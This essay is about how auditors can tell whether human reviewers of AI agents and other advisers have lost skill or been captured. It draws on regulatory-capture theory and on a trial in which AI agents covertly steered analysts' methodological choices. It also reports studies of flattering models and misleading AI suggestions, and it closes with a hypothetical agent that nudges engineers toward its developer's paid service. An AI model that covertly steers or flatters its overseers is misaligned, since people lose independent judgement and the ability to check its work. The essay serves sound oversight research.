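A reviewer who never has to find a fault may also forget how. Bainbridge (1983) called it an "irony of automation" that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the same is happening to people who supervise AI agents, and that newcomers may never learn the skills they need to check the work. Some of the research they cite is about people using AI for their own tasks, such as writing essays, so it is only indirect evidence about reviewers.

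The auditor can distinguish lost skill from lost attention by testing the manager twice. He first plants 20 faults in her ordinary work. Some months later, he gives her a similar set and tells her that half the requests are faulty. If she catches six the first time and 18 the second, she still knows how to find them. If she catches six and then seven, reminding her to concentrate is unlikely to help. Ghanem recommends that reviewers regularly practice without the machine's help, and that they be tested regularly on how many planted faults they can find without it.

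Planted faults might also keep the manager alert, since they make faults less rare. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short burst of frequent targets, with feedback on every answer, made people more willing to report targets during a long stretch afterward when targets were rare. A company could start each week with ten practice requests, five of them faulty. It should expect the manager to refuse more sound requests too, because she will need less evidence to refuse.

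Other attempts have been less encouraging. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases didn't catch more cancers than having two people screen the images. A second reader takes more staff time than a few planted requests, but that time may be well spent on a contract that could bankrupt the company.

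### When she suspects a test

Pistillo and colleagues warn that tests with planted flaws probably overstate how much reviewers catch, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Catching one planted request can be enough to make a manager suspicious. If an auditor then tells her it was a test, she will read later requests with unusual care, while a colleague who approved the same request will carry on as before.

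The auditor could warn everyone that tests may come at any time. This is fairer to the manager and should make her read more carefully, but she may go back to skimming if the company cancels the tests to save money. The auditor should also keep the test cases secret and replace them regularly, as Ghanem advises, or reviewers will learn to recognise the tests instead of the faults.

### Sound requests that she doesn't want

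A fake gun, a missed tumour and a hidden way into a computer system are bad whoever the reviewer is, but many requests that a manager ought to refuse conflict only with her own priorities. For example, she may object to a well-planned, fairly priced conference only because she thinks her staff go to too many. To refuse it, she has to read the request, remember her priorities and be willing to disappoint the person who asked.

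Suppose the auditor plants ten requests with errors and ten sound requests for conferences that the principal has said she doesn't want. She refuses nine of the first group and two of the second. She evidently reads well, but she may dislike conferences less than she claimed, find it awkward to say no, or have gradually come to see conferences as her staff do. A combined score of 11 out of 20 would hide the difference between the two groups and make her look like a mediocre reader. Planting only errors would miss the difference too, because she would score nine out of ten.

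## How can a captured principal be told from a satisfied one?

A manager who now approves conferences she used to oppose may have reconsidered their value, or her staff may have worn her down. Suppose she also wrote, when she took the job, that a staff laptop should cost no more than $900. After three years of lunches with the supplier, she approves laptops at $1,400 and calls the price fair. She is captured if she judges prices his way because of his influence, and satisfied if she has good reasons of her own, perhaps because she has learned that cheap laptops break.

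A captured manager can do well on most of the earlier tests. She reads each request, asks questions, and sends back the one that leaves out the warranty. She also catches planted requests with wrong totals. When the auditor asks for her positions, she says that a good laptop costs about $1,400, and the requests match that price. Planting an overpriced laptop may not expose her either, because her judgement of a fair price has shifted, and an auditor who relied on her current positions wouldn't count $1,400 as overpriced.

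### What a claim of capture has to show

Regulators pose this problem on a larger scale, because an agency that keeps deciding in an industry's favour may be under the industry's influence or may think the industry is right. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. They want anyone who alleges capture to provide:

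- a "defeasible" model of the public interest, meaning one specific enough for someone to show that it is wrong
- evidence that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's
- evidence that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

An outcome that favours an industry doesn't prove that the regulator was captured, because a regulator may help an industry by mistake, by coincidence, or as a by-product of serving the public. Carpenter and Moss make this point against the economist George Stigler, who thought researchers should deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual ones. They quote another economist, Roger Noll, who pointed out that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

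Even a document that seems to admit capture may prove little. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to share the railroads' views more and more as it grew older. Scholars have often cited his letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss note that it contains only a prediction, from someone who may have had an interest in the matter. The closest they come to a proven case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the US airline business, and even there they question the evidence that the airlines caused the policy.

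*Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter, 2014) lists reasons other than capture why an agency's decisions might match an industry's wishes. The agency may be representing people who agree with the industry, it may sensibly give weight to other features of the firms, or the public and the industry may want the same thing. Carpenter had earlier published a mathematical model in which a regulator that learns can protect producers without being captured by them.

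The manager could do something similar. Suppose she has bought 200 laptops from her usual supplier and four have failed. She can be fairly confident that his failure rate is below about 5%. A new supplier has sold her five laptops and none has failed, but a true failure rate of 45% would still produce that record one time in twenty. She therefore has a good reason to ask the new supplier for more proof, even though doing so protects her usual supplier from competition.

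To accuse the usual supplier of capturing her, the auditor would need a benchmark, such as the lowest yearly cost of a laptop that does the job, and evidence that her decisions had moved away from it and that the supplier had intended this. Intent is the hardest to prove. If the salesman just enjoys her company and she has come to trust him, Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture, even though her employer overpays. *Regulatory Capture Recaptured*, a review of the book, notes that the definition sets a high barrier to establishing capture. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss real cases because they think false diagnoses are more common.

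An auditor doesn't need to prove intent if he only wants to know whether a manager's approvals still reflect her independent judgement. He should require that proof before accusing anybody, and he shouldn't assume that capture makes her review worthless. Carpenter and Moss call capture "weak" when it reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves the public better off than with no regulation. A manager captured by the laptop supplier may still save her company a lot of money on travel.

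### Lukes and the shaping of preferences

Steven Lukes's *Power: A Radical View* (1974) gives the best-known account of power that works by changing what people want. It distinguishes three dimensions of power. People can prevail in an open disagreement, keep an issue off the agenda, or shape what others believe and want so that they never disagree. Staff who get the manager's boss to overrule her have prevailed openly. Staff who leave the $900 laptop off her list have controlled the agenda, as executives can by showing a board only one option. A supplier who convinces her that $1,400 is fair has used the third dimension, and she no longer disagrees, so there is no disagreement for anyone to see.

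An observer who calls this power over her has to claim that her real interests differ from what she says she wants. Critics object that he can then overrule what anyone says about their own interests. If the manager says she is happy with the laptops, he can reply that her happiness shows how thoroughly the supplier has influenced her, and nothing she says could count as evidence against his claim.

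Lukes thought evidence could support such claims if it showed what people would choose with more independence. He discussed Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in US cities, including Gary, Indiana, which US Steel dominated. Lukes argued that people would rather not be poisoned, other things being equal, even if they never say so. That assumption is safe, but the auditor can't make an equally safe one about the right price for a laptop.

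He can partly answer the objection by setting aside his own opinion of laptops and looking at what the manager wanted before she met the supplier, what other people with her goals decide, and what she decides when somebody else gives her the facts. None of these reveals a preference that nobody has influenced, since even her original $900 limit may have come from an advertisement.

### Comparing her decisions with an earlier mandate

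The auditor looks for a standard that predates the supplier's influence, such as the principal's first memo, the company's purchasing policy or, if the principal is a regulator, the law that created it. He applies that standard to 50 recent laptop requests. If the principal approved all 50 but ten fail the standard, the auditor has found a change worth explaining.

Honest learning could explain the change. Suppose the $900 laptops lasted 18 months and the $1,400 ones last four years. The cheaper laptop then costs $600 a year and the more expensive one $350, so she was right to drop her old limit. Her rule has changed, but her goal is still to spend as little as possible. The auditor should compare her decisions with her goal as well as her rule, and take the laptops' lifetimes from the company's repair records. If the four-year figure comes only from the salesman, she may have learned something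 false.

Her goal may also have changed, for instance if she now thinks staff deserve good equipment. People change their goals for respectable reasons, so a changed goal doesn't prove capture. But if the company gave her the goal, she should have asked before replacing it, whether or not anyone influenced her.

Judgements also drift when nobody is lobbying. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 57 scientists rated the same research idea again after some time, and their scores rose by 0.61 points. The auditor therefore needs a comparison with something this supplier doesn't sell, such as chairs. The manager's limit for laptops has risen by 56%. If her limit for chairs has risen by 10%, inflation and ordinary drift could account for perhaps 10 of the 56 percentage points.

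He can also count how often her opinions have moved toward the supplier's view. If she could predict that next year's evidence would bring her closer to that view, she should already have moved closer, so honest learning should sometimes move her away from it. Suppose she has changed her mind about ten things, and nine of the changes suit the supplier. If the changes were independent and each was equally likely to go either way, nine or more would suit the supplier only about one time in a hundred. But the changes may not be independent. Once she learns that cheap equipment breaks, she may rightly change her mind about laptops, monitors and keyboards together. She may also have started out unfairly suspicious of the supplier, and then most of what she learned would be in the supplier's favour.

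### Giving the same file to people the supplier hasn't met

Next, the auditor could give the 50 requests and the manager's original goal to three managers from other departments who have never met the supplier and don't know what she decided. Suppose they approve 20 of the requests and she approved 45.

The panel may know less than she does. She may remember the weekend when the supplier replaced a broken machine within two hours, which isn't in any file. So the auditor asks her what persuaded her, checks her answers, and gives a second panel the facts that hold up. If that panel approves 40 requests, the new facts explain 20 of the 25 approvals that separated her from the first panel. The other five may come from friendship with the salesman, from experience she can't put into words, or from the ordinary disagreement between any two groups. A third panel with the same facts as the second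 would show how large that disagreement is.

Agreement can also mislead. If her staff wrote the file and left out the cheaper laptops, the panel might approve everything without knowing about them. The four judges in the Carter Page case were each new to the application, but all relied on the FBI for the facts. At least some panel members should therefore get their own prices. They should also avoid consulting the AI model that her staff used to prepare the requests, or both groups may pick up the same preferences from it.

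### Changing who briefs her, and when

If the principal changed her mind before the supplier briefed her, the briefing didn't cause the change, although earlier contact with the supplier might have. If she changed it afterwards, the briefing may have captured her or informed her, and timing alone can't show which. Timing can't even prove that the briefing had an effect, because the supplier may have arranged it after hearing that she was already coming round to its view.

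The company could deal with the salesman's choice of timing by setting the meeting dates by lot. Suppose ten of 20 managers are assigned to meet him in March and the other ten in May. In April the auditor asks all 20 for a fair laptop price. If the March group says $1,300 on average and the May group says $1,000, the meetings probably raised the March group's average, though ten managers in each group would give only a rough estimate of how much.

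One test of whether a manager has learned something from a supplier is how she responds to better and worse evidence. If she is learning, repair records for 500 laptops should change her position more than records for five, and she should reverse the change if the supplier's figures prove wrong. If she finds a new reason for the same price each time an old one fails, learning probably doesn't explain her position. People are often slow to give up a mistaken belief even when nobody has captured them, so she may need time.

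The auditor could also change who supplies the options, for example by having the accounts department, instead of her staff, prepare the laptop comparison for six months. If she chooses the $1,400 model from her staff's comparison and the $900 model from the accountants', her decision depends on who briefs her. Economists would say that the people briefing her have real authority without formal authority. Her judgement may still be sound, because the two departments gave her different facts. The auditor should then give her both comparisons, and give them to other managers in the opposite order. If people make about the same choice whichever comparison they read first, they are probably weighing the facts. If she sides with the supplier every time, he may have captured her or he may be right, and the panel can help to decide which.

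### A trial in which a coin chose the agent's opinion

An experiment can separate an adviser's influence from the merits of the advice by randomly assigning what the adviser argues for. Anthropic researchers Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin did this with AI agents in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026). In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues cited the experiment as a reason to doubt that a person's formal authorisation is enough to make a decision really human.

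According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 analysts experienced in working out cause and effect from data used Anthropic's Claude Code to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farmers' cooperative. They had to recommend whether to expand or end the programme, and along the way they made four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. One choice, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, was whether to measure productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of cost.

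For each choice, the researchers secretly picked an option at random and told the agent to argue for it without distorting the data, but to concede if the evidence went against it. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time.

The researchers compared the 86% match with 50%, the rate they would expect if the agent had no influence. Because the agent favours each option half the time, the expected rate is 50% even when one option is much more popular. If 90% of analysts would choose harvest per hectare whatever the agent said, the agent would match 90% of them when it favoured that option and 10% when it favoured the other, for an average of 50%. An 86% match would result if analysts followed the agent on 72% of choices and ignored it on the other 28%.

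Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports a match ranging from 81% for which farms to include to 92% for how to measure productivity. Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent argued for its own. They switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed.

### Had the analysts been captured, or had they learned something?

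Any one of these analysts could defend her choice well. She heard a sound argument for measuring harvest per hectare and accepted it. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out that following a convincing and methodologically sensible argument doesn't in itself mean giving up one's independence. But if the coin had landed the other way, she would probably have accepted a sound argument for the other measure. An auditor who interviewed her would find a careful professional with good reasons, and could see the agent's influence only by comparing her with analysts whose agents had argued the opposite.

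Asking the analysts whether the agent had swayed them wouldn't have revealed much. Mediafax reports that 77% of them reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, while only 15% said where the arguments came from. Of those who answered a closing questionnaire, 52% thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced these people about as much as it had those who admitted that it led.

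Human experts can be just as unaware of other influences. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups equally. The undergraduates admitted this, but most of the agents denied it and said they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

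The 86% figure probably overstates how much an ordinary agent would sway an ordinary reviewer. The researchers strengthened the agents' preferences and offered only choices in which both options were defensible. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI's position in 86% of cases* adds that the trial covered a single task. The analysts typically spent about an hour on it, so the trial can't show whether an agent permanently changes a person's standards, as the supplier may have done over three years of lunches.

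The agent also had less effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. TecnoAndroid reports that the main analysis gave a p-value of 0.069 on a measure that also counted the option of prolonging the programme. This test was one-tailed, so it looked for an effect in only one direction. A two-tailed test would give roughly 0.14, so chance could plausibly explain this part of the result.

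According to the researchers, the effect was weaker because the analysts had already calculated the programme's effect when they made their recommendation, and had a fixed threshold to compare it with, a productivity gain of 3–4%. This matters for writing mandates because a threshold set in advance is hard for an adviser to shift. But Obozrevatel adds that the agent's earlier advice could have affected the calculations. A manager with a firm limit of $350 a year per laptop would be vulnerable in the same way if the supplier told her how many years to divide the price by.

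Another 11 analysts chose to work without an agent. Six of them made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 who used one. Those who worked alone had less experience on average, so we can't attribute the difference to the agent. But the trial also isn't evidence that the analysts would have done better without help.

### When the advice is wrong, and when people like it

Learning is a weaker excuse when the adviser is wrong. TecnoAndroid describes a July 2026 study by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, with 3,132 participants in five experiments. The researchers asked people difficult questions, always let them say they didn't know, and showed some of them deliberately wrong AI suggestions. People who saw the suggestions were much less likely to admit ignorance. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence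 almost doubled. Paying them for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

These people weren't reviewing work in their own field, so a manager who knows laptops should do better, but expertise isn't a complete defence. The Transmitter also mentions a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid.

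An auditor can learn little from a principal's satisfaction with her adviser about whether her judgement is still independent. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which flattering AI models endorsed their users more often than human judges did, and users preferred and trusted those models. They also cite a study of real conversations with Claude in which users' beliefs, values or actions became less aligned with reality, and the users rated those conversations favourably. People also like advisers who are right, so high ratings neither show capture nor rule it out.

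### Tossing the coin at work

A company could borrow the trial's design to check the engineers who approve its agents' work. Suppose it finds 40 decisions where either of two software libraries would do, and secretly tosses a coin each time to decide which one the agent recommends. If the engineers' choices match the recommendation 34 times, the 95% interval for the matching rate runs from about 70% to 94%, so the agent is clearly influencing them.

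That could still be harmless, because taking advice is fine when both options are good. To check, the company should add some decisions where its own tests have shown that one library is worse, and have the agent recommend that one. It should also set up a block to stop the bad code from reaching customers. Engineers who are weighing the evidence should follow the agent much less often on these decisions. If they follow it just as often, they aren't learning from its arguments.

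The harmless choices may be a problem even for engineers who reject every bad library. In the test, the coin splits those choices evenly, but in ordinary work an agent might recommend its developer's own paid service whenever the alternatives are about equally good. The engineers could defend each approval, but after 200 of them, changing supplier might be very expensive for the company.
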